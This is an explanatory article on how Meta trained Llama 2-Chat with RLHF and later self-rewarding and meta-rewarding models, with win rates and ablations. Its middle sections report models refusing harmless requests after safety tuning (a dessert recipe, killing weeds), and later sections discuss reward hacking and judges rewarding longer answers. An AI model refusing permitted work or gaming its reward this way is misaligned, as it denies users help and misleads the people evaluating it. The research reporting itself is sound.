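Meta subtracted the Kullback-Leibler penalty from the transformed score. The penalty was β times the drift from the original model, with β set at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. With β at 0.01, a drift of 100 lowers the score by one point, which is one standard deviation of the whitened reward. For an answer of 250 tokens, that drift means very roughly that each token has become 1.5 times as probable as it was under the original model. The model could therefore change a good deal despite the penalty.

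Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A round took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so the whole stage took between 18 and 37 hours.

### Results against ChatGPT

Meta tracked Llama 2-Chat's progress with its own reward models, which was cheaper and faster than asking people. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. The final version won less often when GPT-4 was the judge, but still more than 60% of the time.

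Touvron and colleagues also checked for reward hacking with a separate reward model trained on public data. If Llama 2-Chat had been exploiting weaknesses in Meta's reward models, its scores on those models would probably have risen without a matching rise on the public one. The team saw no divergence and suggested that regularly updating the reward models had helped prevent it.

Human raters found Llama 2-Chat 70B about equal to a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Three raters compared each pair of answers, on around 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Without the ties, it won about 53%. That is lower than its win rate when GPT-4 was the judge, although the two tests used different prompts.

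Both models received a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat. ChatGPT apparently benefited from the prompt, because Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from Meta's headline figure to 44% when the team ran ChatGPT without it.

The test left out coding and reasoning. Including them would probably have changed the results, since the pretrained Llama 2 was far behind OpenAI's models on code. Style also affected the ratings. When both models answered a factual question correctly, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's way of writing.

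To assess safety, raters checked the models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts for violations of safety standards. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models. Meta had written both the prompts and the standards, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the standards probably favoured its own models. A model can also have a low violation rate but give poor answers. Falcon, an open model, had about as few violations as the 34B Llama 2-Chat, partly because its replies were often a sentence or two long, but its average rating for safety and helpfulness was much lower.

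### More safety data and more refusals

Touvron and colleagues tested whether safety training made the model less helpful. They trained six versions of the model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. The two reward models then scored each version's answers to the test prompts.

As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose considerably and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the team suggested was because the model already had enough helpfulness data. Despite the stable average, the researchers noticed that models with more safety data were more cautious with some harmless questions.

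One example involved a dessert called "sex in a pan". The model trained without safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish. With half of the safety data, the model called the question inappropriate and offensive. With all of it, the model warned against sexual activity with a pan. With more safety data, the safety score rose from 0.53 to 0.92 and the helpfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Each successive answer was therefore less helpful by Meta's measure, but would have earned more reward on a tagged prompt.

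Touvron and colleagues measured this problem by training a classifier to detect refusals and counting false refusals, where the model turned down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. These were very rare on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, rising from one case (0.006%) to eight (0.05%) as the team added safety data.

The team also wrote 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On these, the false-refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. After the release, the blog post *llama we doing this again* dismissed the 0.05% figure as absurd, and a reader replied that the figure applied only to the helpfulness prompts.

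Outside researchers found an even higher rate of refusing safe questions in the released model. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions for *XSTest* that resembled unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or where to buy a can of coke. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat 70B fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, often by declining and then answering anyway. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game.

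Much of this came from the system prompt. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Meta removed the prompt from its recommended settings after an early version of the study and other criticism. The remaining refusals must have come from the model itself, and Röttger and colleagues attribute them to oversensitivity to particular words. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and partly refused 2%, while refusing all but one of the unsafe questions in the test. A model could therefore refuse unsafe questions without refusing as many safe ones as Llama 2-Chat did.

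Röttger and colleagues designed all the safe questions to provoke this kind of mistake, so the refusal rates on them are not representative of everyday use. Touvron and colleagues admitted in their paper that the safety tuning sometimes went too far. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger set of borderline prompts that Meta built for the next generation to measure false refusals alongside violations. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments in January 2024 included no comparable safety tests.

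### Learning from the model's own prompted answers

Some of Llama 2-Chat's safety training used answers generated by the model rather than written by people. Touvron and colleagues had noticed that placing a short instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt led the model to give safer answers. They used a method called context distillation to train the model to answer this way without the instruction.

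The model first answered the adversarial prompt with the instruction in place. Meta then fine-tuned it to give the same answer without the instruction, so in effect it learned to behave as if the instruction were always there.

Annotators had labelled the adversarial prompts by type of risk, so Meta could also give the model a more specific instruction with an outline for the answer. For a prompt that asked for misinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the claim, provide evidence and point to other sources. These outlines raised the safety scores more than a general instruction did.

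Context distillation could also make good answers worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model normally explained that the symbol came from a 19th-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, it objected to political stereotypes and didn't explain the symbol's origin.

To limit such damage, Meta used context distillation only on adversarial prompts and kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the model's original answer. This helped most on prompts the model had handled badly and usually left good answers unchanged.

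The chat model therefore wrote both candidate answers, and another model chose between them. Rejection sampling worked in much the same way, except that all its candidates came from the same kind of prompt. People still played a large part. They wrote the adversarial prompts and the outlines, and their comparisons had trained the safety reward model. But in 2023, before the self-rewarding work began, Meta was already training on data that models had written and selected.

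Meta used a related method, which it called Ghost Attention, to make the model keep following instructions in long conversations. Early versions would stop following an instruction, such as to act as Napoleon, after a few turns. The team attached the instruction to every user message, sampled answers from the latest model, then trained on those answers with the instruction left only in the first message. In a small human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention recalled such details 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. With it, the model recalled them every time for 20 turns.

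### Why people could still judge a better writer

In a passage titled "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues start from the idea that people can judge writing that is better than their own. During annotation, the model can produce answers that even the best annotators would not have thought of. The reward model learns from the annotators' choices to give the worst answers low scores, and training gradually removes them. They even suggest that RLHF is the main reason language models surpass human annotators at some writing tasks.

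Thomas Scialom, the paper's last author, described how he came to this view in a July 2024 interview with Latent Space. He had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and had planned to spend much of it on another 100,000 written answers. A few weeks into the project, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators' own. He first suspected that the annotators were bad, but when he looked at the answers he found that the model was good.

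Scialom attributed the improvement after pretraining "100% to RLHF" rather than to written examples, although the model still needed some written examples before RLHF could begin.

He makes a stronger claim than the 2023 paper, which says only that the fine-tuned model's answers were "often competitive" with the annotators'. The published results also don't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF. Meta did not report results for a model trained on the extra 100,000 written answers, so nobody can compare RLHF with spending the same money on those answers.

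The argument is also more convincing for some tasks than for others. A reader can choose between two poems by taste, but choosing between two medical explanations or two computer programs may require knowledge they lack. Scialom said in the interview that he would have expected written examples to work better for code, where an answer is either correct or not. He said comparisons generally gave better results there too, because they were cheaper and easier to collect in large numbers. Even for ordinary prompts, people have to see a difference between the answers, and by the last batches Meta's annotators were marking a growing share of pairs as too close to judge.

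## Self-rewarding language models, January 2024

In the second half of 2023, Meta researchers including Jason Weston published two methods. One had a model grade its own training examples, and the other trained a model on preference pairs in repeated rounds. The researchers combined the two methods in January 2024.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues started with 3,200 human-written answers and 502,000 web passages. They trained a model to guess which instruction each passage might answer. A passage about Art Deco jewellery, for example, became the answer to a request for the period's most popular diamond cuts. Many of these examples were poor, and training on all of them didn't help, so the researchers used a model trained only on the human-written answers to grade every example out of five. After a second round of grading, they kept about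 42,000 of the best. Their 70B model, built on Llama 2, beat OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 in 87.94% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat 70B reached 92.66%, but with 1.4 million human annotations.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, introduced an alternative to DPO called the pairwise cringe loss. It makes the chosen answer more probable, and for each token of the rejected answer it trains the model to prefer another of its own likely tokens. The loss approaches zero once the chosen answer is much more probable than the rejected one. After a first round of training on human comparisons, the model wrote four new answers to each prompt, a fixed reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Xu and colleagues also repeated DPO in this way and called it iterative DPO. With a 7B Llama model, the win rate against text-davinci-003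 was 48.5% for PPO, 50.2% for DPO, 53.6% for iterative DPO and 54.7% for the pairwise cringe loss.

A second round therefore added 3.4 points to DPO, and changing the loss as well added only 1.1 more. Yuan and colleagues, including Li, Xu and Weston, kept the repeated rounds and used ordinary DPO. Their main change was to replace the fixed reward model with the model they were training, which scored its own answers much as Li's model had graded web passages.

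### The human seed data

Yuan and colleagues started with the pretrained Llama 2 70B, which had no chat training. They fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people had written and ranked replies to prompts.

Yuan and colleagues used one set to teach the model to answer prompts. It contained 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, all in English and from the first turn of a conversation, and included only answers that people had ranked first. They also trained a separate model on this set alone as the baseline for their experiments.

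The other set contained 1,630 examples of judging. Each presented a question and an answer inside the five-point scoring prompt, followed by a short justification and a score. Open Assistant has only rankings, so Yuan and colleagues had the baseline model write the justifications and scores. They kept its judgements only where its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some judgements with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often.

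People didn't write any of the judgements, but their rankings decided which ones the model learned from. This filter checked only the order of the scores, so a judgement with bad reasoning could pass if the order was right.

In one of the examples, someone answered "Who are you?" by saying they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The model gave the answer one point for relevance and none for the other four criteria, partly because the fourth criterion requires an answer clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective.

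The human rankings followed somewhat different standards from the scoring prompt. Under the guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), people had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and penalize replies that lacked adequate warnings or hid the information among superfluous details. The scoring prompt also discourages extraneous information, but it never mentions factual accuracy or warnings. Anything the model learned about judging those two came from the rankings or from its earlier training.

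Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Learning to judge did not make its answers worse. In a test with GPT-4 as the judge, M1 won 30.5% of the comparisons with the baseline, lost 30.9% and tied the rest.

### One round of self-rewarding

M1 then went through the following steps to become M2:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt.
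3. M1 scored each answer three times with the five-point prompt, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair. If the two averages were equal, Yuan and colleagues discarded the prompt.
5. DPO trained M1 on these pairs.

M2 went through the same steps with a fresh set of prompts to become M3.

Yuan and colleagues sampled the model's judgements with some randomness, so the same answer could get a 3 and then a 4. They therefore had the model score each answer three times and averaged the scores, which reduces the noise and also makes ties less common. If each score is a whole number from 0 to 5, the average of three has 16 possible values, compared with six for a single score.

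In slides for a July 2024 conference, Yuan and colleagues used the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" with four possible answers. The scores below are invented to show how the method would handle them.

| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: explains gravity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| B: explains war | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| C: describes the Moon as a natural satellite | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
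| D: says that people went to the Moon | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |

Answer D becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. DPO then makes D more probable relative to B than it was under M1. Answers A and C are not used, so it doesn't matter whether the model ranked those two correctly.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gives the widest gap in scores, which should make it less likely that the worse answer is marked as the better one. But the judge has often overrated the top answer, so the method tends to select the judge's mistakes along with the best answers.

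Real pairs could be much closer than this. In one from the first round, the prompt asks for smartphone photography tips. Both answers list eight tips, starting with cleaning the lens, and are about equally long. They give nearly the same advice in nearly the same order. The chosen answer names three editing apps and adds a closing sentence about practice, but many readers would struggle to say which is better. Meta's annotators had faced the same difficulty in their last batches for Llama 2-Chat.

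The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues say they used about 5,000 prompts in the first round, to save time, and 15,000 in the second, so about 79% of the prompts led to a pair in the first round and 46% in the second. They do not explain the drop. M2's answers may have been more alike, or M2 may have given more of them the same score.

If each answer is scored three times, four answers to each of 15,000 prompts require 180,000 judgements. The model could make these without annotators, but the two rounds together produced only 10,906 pairs, less than 1% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2-Chat.

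### Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo

Yuan and colleagues first compared their models with each other on 256 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a disagreement between the two judgements counted as a tie. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of the comparisons and lost 11.7%. M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost 12.5%.

For comparisons with other companies' models they used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The win rates were as follows:

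| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|
| M1 | 9.94 |
| M2 | 15.38 |
| M3 | 20.44 |
| Instruction backtranslation, Llama 2 70B | 10.12 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 13.87 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 15.76 |
| Gemini Pro | 16.85 |
| Claude 2 | 17.19 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 22.07 |

M1 did about as well as the backtranslation model, which started from the same number of Open Assistant answers. After one round of self-rewarding, M2 outperformed Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had built on the same pretrained model.

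This is an impressive result for so little human data, but it is not a controlled comparison of the two training methods. Meta had also trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions through long conversations, and a benchmark of single instructions barely measures either ability. M3 also lost about four out of five comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

The January paper covered three models, of which only M2 and M3 had learned from their own judgements. In the version for the July conference, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth model, which reached 22.97%. The gain from each round of self-rewarding had fallen from 5.44 points to 5.06 and then 2.53. The team had hoped for "continual" improvement but expected it to level off.

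### Longer answers

The models' average answer on AlpacaEval also grew, from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might account for some of the improvement, because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (April 2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told several models to answer "with as much detail as possible" and measured how easily this raised their win rates. The instruction alone raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 23.2%, a gain of 7.4 points with no training. The self-rewarding model gained 10.5 points between M1 and M3, while its answers more than doubled in length. By M3 they were longer than those of GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 2,049 characters.

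Dubois and colleagues also proposed a correction. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's decisions, with three terms inside the same logistic function that reward models use:

probability of winning = σ(model + length + instruction)

The first term represents the model's quality, the second the difference in length between the two answers, and the third the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate, for each instruction, of how likely the model would be to win if both answers were equally long. The average of these estimates is the length-controlled win rate.

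The correction made the results less sensitive to length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its uncorrected win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

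Yuan and colleagues reported only win rates that were not corrected for length, even in the July version, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to longer answers, though some of it very probably was. The method could have produced the longer answers, because even a slight preference for length in the model's judging would carry over into its training pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* later reduced this effect by choosing a shorter answer when scores were close.

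### Ratings by the researchers

The Decoder's *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback* questioned whether a high AlpacaEval score meant better performance in practice. It pointed to GPT-4's preference for long answers and for models trained on GPT-4's own output. The self-rewarding models were not trained on GPT-4's output, so the second preference would not have helped them. The Decoder also said the team planned human evaluations.

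Yuan and colleagues also reported a small human evaluation, which compared the baseline's answers to 50 prompts with those of M1, M2 and M3. Three people judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. The models' advantage over the baseline grew with each round, as it had when GPT-4 was the judge.

This makes it less likely that the improvement existed only in GPT-4's judgements. However, the raters were the paper's authors, and 50 prompts are too few to measure small differences. Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT used around 4,000. People tend to favour longer answers too, so the test does not remove the effect of length.

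### Reasoning and older benchmarks

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

Results were similar on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. The overall score rose from 6.85 for the baseline to 7.25 for M3. Writing improved from 8.83 to 9.58 and role-play from 8.15 to 8.73. Mathematics rose from 3.00 to 3.50 and coding from 3.50 to 4.20, but both remained weak. In reasoning, M3 scored 4.80, above M1's 4.35 but below the baseline's 5.30.

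Yuan and colleagues attributed the weak results in these subjects to the Open Assistant prompts, few of which require reasoning. This is probably part of the explanation. Another part may be that the model was judging its own work without a correct answer to check against. If it can't solve a mathematics problem, it often can't tell which of its four attempts is right. The scoring prompt also doesn't ask it to check the solution.

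The models also took nine older benchmarks that test knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Yuan and colleagues described the results as roughly stable, but M3 did worse than M1 on seven of the nine. Some of the changes were:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B, pretrained | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
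| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

On several of these benchmarks, including both ARC tests, researchers check which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer. Yuan and colleagues argued that this is a poor test of a model trained to write good replies. But their objection doesn't apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model writes its own answer and the scores also fell in both rounds.

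These losses were mostly a few points, and fine-tuning for chat often causes similar ones. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval doubled while its scores fell on most tests with known correct answers, which is a reason to treat the win rate as a measure of how appealing the answers were to a judge, not of general ability.

### How well the models judged

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the models became better judges, since each round depends on the scores from the one before. They used 541 Open Assistant examples kept out of the training data and measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model put two answers in the same order as people had.

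| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairwise accuracy (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| All answers to a prompt in the human order (%) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Answers given 5 out of 5 that people had ranked first (%) | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of these came from adding the 1,630 judging examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered with human rankings. The two rounds of self-rewarding added only 1.7 and 1.3 points. The test set was small and the paper reported no margins of error, so chance could account for part of those gains. The second round also left one other measure unchanged and slightly lowered another.

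The models' judging improved even though the pairs in the self-rewarding rounds contained ordinary questions and answers, not examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the models had become better at following instructions in general, and that scoring an answer is another instruction to follow.

The 81.7% accuracy on Open Assistant data is not comparable with the 63.2% that Meta's helpfulness reward model achieved on Meta's own comparisons. In Open Assistant, different people wrote the answers, and the quality varied widely. During self-rewarding, the model chose between four of its own answers, which were probably much more alike. Its accuracy on those may well have been lower, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure it.

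The test also cannot show that a model judges better than people, because it counts the human ranking as correct. Such a model would lose points wherever it disagreed with the ranking. The paper opens with the claim that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback, but these results show only that the model agreed with people more often.

### Removing parts of the method

Yuan and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered.

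In one experiment, the researchers left out the judging examples and started from the baseline model. The model didn't always give its scores in the right format, and most of the scores it did give were 4, so the responses to many prompts tied. The same number of prompts as before produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models still improved on the baseline but were far behind M2 and M3. The experiment shows that the judging examples were important, but not whether they helped mainly by making the judgements more accurate or by producing more pairs.

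Yuan and colleagues also tried training on good examples alone instead of preference pairs. They added 11,254 answers to which the model had given full marks to the supervised fine-tuning data. The new model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. None of the several settings they tried helped.

This is surprising at first, because both instruction backtranslation and Llama 2-Chat's rejection sampling had succeeded by training on selected good answers. But in backtranslation, people had written the text of the answers, so the model had something new to imitate. Rejection sampling relied on reward models trained on far more human data, and it took the best of several answers to each prompt.

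A score of 5 out of 5 from M1 was also a weak sign of quality, since people had ranked only 41.5% of those answers first. The test prompts had 2.85 answers on average, so a random pick would have been right about 35% of the time. Judging a pair is easier, because the model only has to identify the better of two answers.

The last experiment compared two ways of wording the scoring prompt. Li and colleagues' prompt describes each score from 1 to 5 as a separate category, and the model chooses the one that fits. Yuan and colleagues' prompt instead tells the model to add a point for each criterion the answer meets. The baseline model's pairwise accuracy as a judge was 65.1% with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the older one.

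The wording made a difference of 38.5 points, more than twice that of all the later training. Yuan and colleagues thought the additive prompt helped the model divide the task into smaller questions. An accuracy of 26.6% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the model gave many answers the same score, which would not match the human order. But its scores also had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings (−0.18), so ties alone do not explain the result.

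The older prompt had been good enough for instruction backtranslation. Li and colleagues checked their model's grading on 250 examples, 20% of which an expert considered high quality. These high-quality examples made up 44% of the model's selections in the first round and 52% in the second, compared with 88% of GPT-4's. Training on the model's selections still improved its answers, so a judge can be useful even when about half of its selections are wrong, provided that it does clearly better than chance.

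### Safety

The self-rewarding models had no equivalent of Llama 2-Chat's safety reward model, and Yuan and colleagues stated that safety criteria did not explicitly constrain the reward. The scoring prompt was worded so that clear and expert instructions for a crime could earn all five points.

The human data may have offered some protection, since the Open Assistant guidelines penalized replies without adequate warnings. Nobody knows how much of that protection, if any, survived two rounds of training, because Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate the models' safety. They suggested using the same method with a scoring prompt about safety, and hoped the model would catch harder cases as its judging improved, but they did not test this.

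The researchers also left open whether the method was vulnerable to reward hacking. They used GPT-4's judgements and their own ratings as outside checks, but GPT-4 may share some of the model's preferences, including its preference for long answers.

### Help from people and other models

The model is called "self-rewarding" because it wrote and scored all the answers in its preference pairs. Other parts of its training depended on people and two other models.

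People wrote the 3,200 answers that the model first learned from. Most of its improvement as a judge came from judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered with human rankings. All this was far less human data than Meta had bought for Llama 2-Chat, but it was carefully selected. Yuan and colleagues could choose the top-ranked answers only because other people had already written and ranked many more.

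Llama 2-Chat 70B generated the new prompts. For each one, Yuan and colleagues gave it eight examples, usually six written by humans and two it had generated earlier. They then filtered out prompts that were too similar to others, were an unsuitable length or contained certain keywords. The 1.4 million human comparisons used in training Llama 2-Chat therefore indirectly influenced the prompts, though not the scores.

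The self-rewarding models could probably have written the prompts themselves. In a small check with 30 sets of examples, M1, M2 and M3 all produced usable new prompts every time. M2 and M3 tended to go on to answer the prompts, so their output would have needed some cleaning. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model to write the prompts because it was simpler and saved time, and they noted that prompts from real users would be better still.

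Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each copy's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. The choice of which version became M2 or M3 therefore depended partly on the judgments of a stronger model, which Anthropic had trained with its own data.

Claude 2 contributed much less information than the thousands of preference pairs, since it only compared a few saved copies. But it used the same kind of judging prompt as AlpacaEval, so it may have favoured copies that GPT-4 would also rate highly, including those with longer answers. Yuan and colleagues did not report a run without Claude 2, so the size of its effect is unknown.

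## Meta-rewarding language models, July 2024

The later rounds of self-rewarding had brought smaller gains. In July 2024, Tianhao Wu of FAIR and Berkeley and seven colleagues, including Yuan, Xu and Weston, proposed a reason in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Self-rewarding trains the model on pairs of answers, so it teaches the model to answer but not to judge. If the judging doesn't improve, the answers soon become as good as the judge can recognize, and further rounds add little and could even lead to reward hacking.

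The researchers presented this as a hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues had seen judging improve slightly without direct training, though perhaps only by chance. In the peer-reviewed version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published in November 2025, the researchers removed the words "We hypothesize" and stated the limitation as a fact. The main results did not change.

Their solution was to have the model compare its own judgments and then train it on the better ones.

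### One round of meta-rewarding

A single model has three roles. As the actor, it answers prompts. As the judge, it scores those answers with the same five-point prompt that Yuan and colleagues used. As the meta-judge, it compares two of its judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. A judgment is all the text the judge writes, both the reasoning and the score.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on the human-ranked judging examples from the self-rewarding work. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. A full round had these steps:

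1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judged each answer eleven times, and the average of the valid scores became the answer's reward.
3. The researchers picked a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, using both the scores and the answers' lengths.
4. For each prompt, they also picked the answer whose scores varied the most.
5. The meta-judge compared every possible pair of judgments of that answer, in both orders.
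6. The researchers turned the results into a rating for each judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings became a preference pair.
7. DPO trained the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments together.

The fourth step selects answers that the model scores inconsistently. If all eleven judgments give an answer a 4, they differ only in their reasoning, but if the scores range from 2 to 5, some must be wrong, and the meta-judge can choose between better and worse scores.

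The researchers settled on eleven judgments per answer because early experiments showed that more did not improve the match with human judgments. Even so, the method took a lot of computation. Judging seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts eleven times requires 385,000 judgments. The eleven judgments of one answer form 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons when the meta-judge sees each pair in both orders. For one answer per prompt, that makes 550,000 comparisons. The model could therefore make more than 900,000 judgments and comparisons in one round, while Meta's annotators made 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat over the whole project.

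### Rating the judgments

The meta-judge's prompt contains the question, the answer, the five-point scoring criteria and two judgments. The model has to consider how closely each judgment follows the criteria, how accurately it evaluates the answer and how consistent it is. It also has to explain its choice before naming a winner.

The meta-judge could favour whichever judgment came first. Besides showing each pair in both orders, the researchers therefore gave different weights to wins from the two positions:

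weight of a win from first position = wins from second position / all wins

weight of a win from second position = wins from first position / all wins

Suppose the judgment shown first wins 68% of the time. A win from first position then counts for 0.32 and a win from second position for 0.68. A judgment that beats another in both orders gets 0.32 + 0.68 = 1. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment is shown first both times, each judgment gets 0.32, so they tie.

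The weighted wins then determine an Elo score for each judgment, named after the rating system used in chess. Writing B_mn for the weighted wins of judgment m over judgment n, and ε for the Elo scores, the researchers chose the scores that maximize

Σ B_mn · log σ(ε_m − ε_n)

These Elo scores use the Bradley-Terry model, as does the ranking loss for Meta's reward models. But a reward model learns to score new answers, while the Elo scores only rank up to eleven judgments of a single answer. The researchers no longer need the scores after picking the best and worst judgments.

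The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments. To stop the judgments from growing, the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. (They don't state the unit, but they measured answers in characters.)

### Choosing shorter answers

To stop answers from growing as they had in the self-rewarding experiments, the new method treats answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter, ρ, determines how similar the scores have to be:

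top tier = scores from (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min up to S_max

bottom tier = scores from S_min up to (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores among the seven answers. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen answer, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected answer.

If the scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4, the top tier starts at 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7. The bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.3. With seven invented answers, the choice would look like this:

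| Answer | Average score | Length in characters | Tier | Use |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2,600 | Top | None |
| B | 4.2 | 2,100 | Top | None |
| C | 3.8 | 1,500 | Top | Chosen |
| D | 3.5 | 1,200 | Neither | None |
| E | 3.2 | 2,300 | Bottom | Rejected |
| F | 2.8 | 1,700 | Bottom | None |
| G | 2.5 | 900 | Bottom | None |

Without length control, DPO would train the model on a pair in which the chosen answer, A, was almost three times as long as the rejected answer, G. Length control instead produces a pair in which the chosen answer is 800 characters shorter than the rejected one.

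The disadvantage is that the two answers are closer in quality. The gap between their scores falls from 2.0 to 0.6, so the judge is more likely to have put them in the wrong order. The smallest possible gap is (1 − 2ρ) times the full range of scores, or 0.4 in this example. The tiers meet at ρ = 0.5 and overlap at higher values.

In the first round, the researchers set ρ to 0, which turns the mechanism off, and instead discarded pairs in which the chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters. They used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. They also tried lower values in the fourth round. The average answer was 2,212 characters long with ρ at 0, compared with 2,003 at 0.4.

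They tested the effect on win rates with a self-rewarding model in its fourth round:

| Length control | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ρ = 0 | 34.68 | 36.11 | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.49 | 35.37 | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.83 | 31.95 | 1,806 |
| Discarding pairs with long answers | 32.90 | 33.33 | 1,982 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 made answers about 12% shorter and lowered the ordinary win rate by more than four points. The length-controlled win rate rose by only about one point. The researchers call length control essential, but in this test it mostly prevented longer answers and did little to improve measured quality.

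### Win rates

The researchers compared their model with a self-rewarding model that had the same starting point. They tested both on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions selected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged the answers in both benchmarks. All figures are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval are length-controlled.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
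|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.92 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| After the judging examples | 25.47 | 25.47 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
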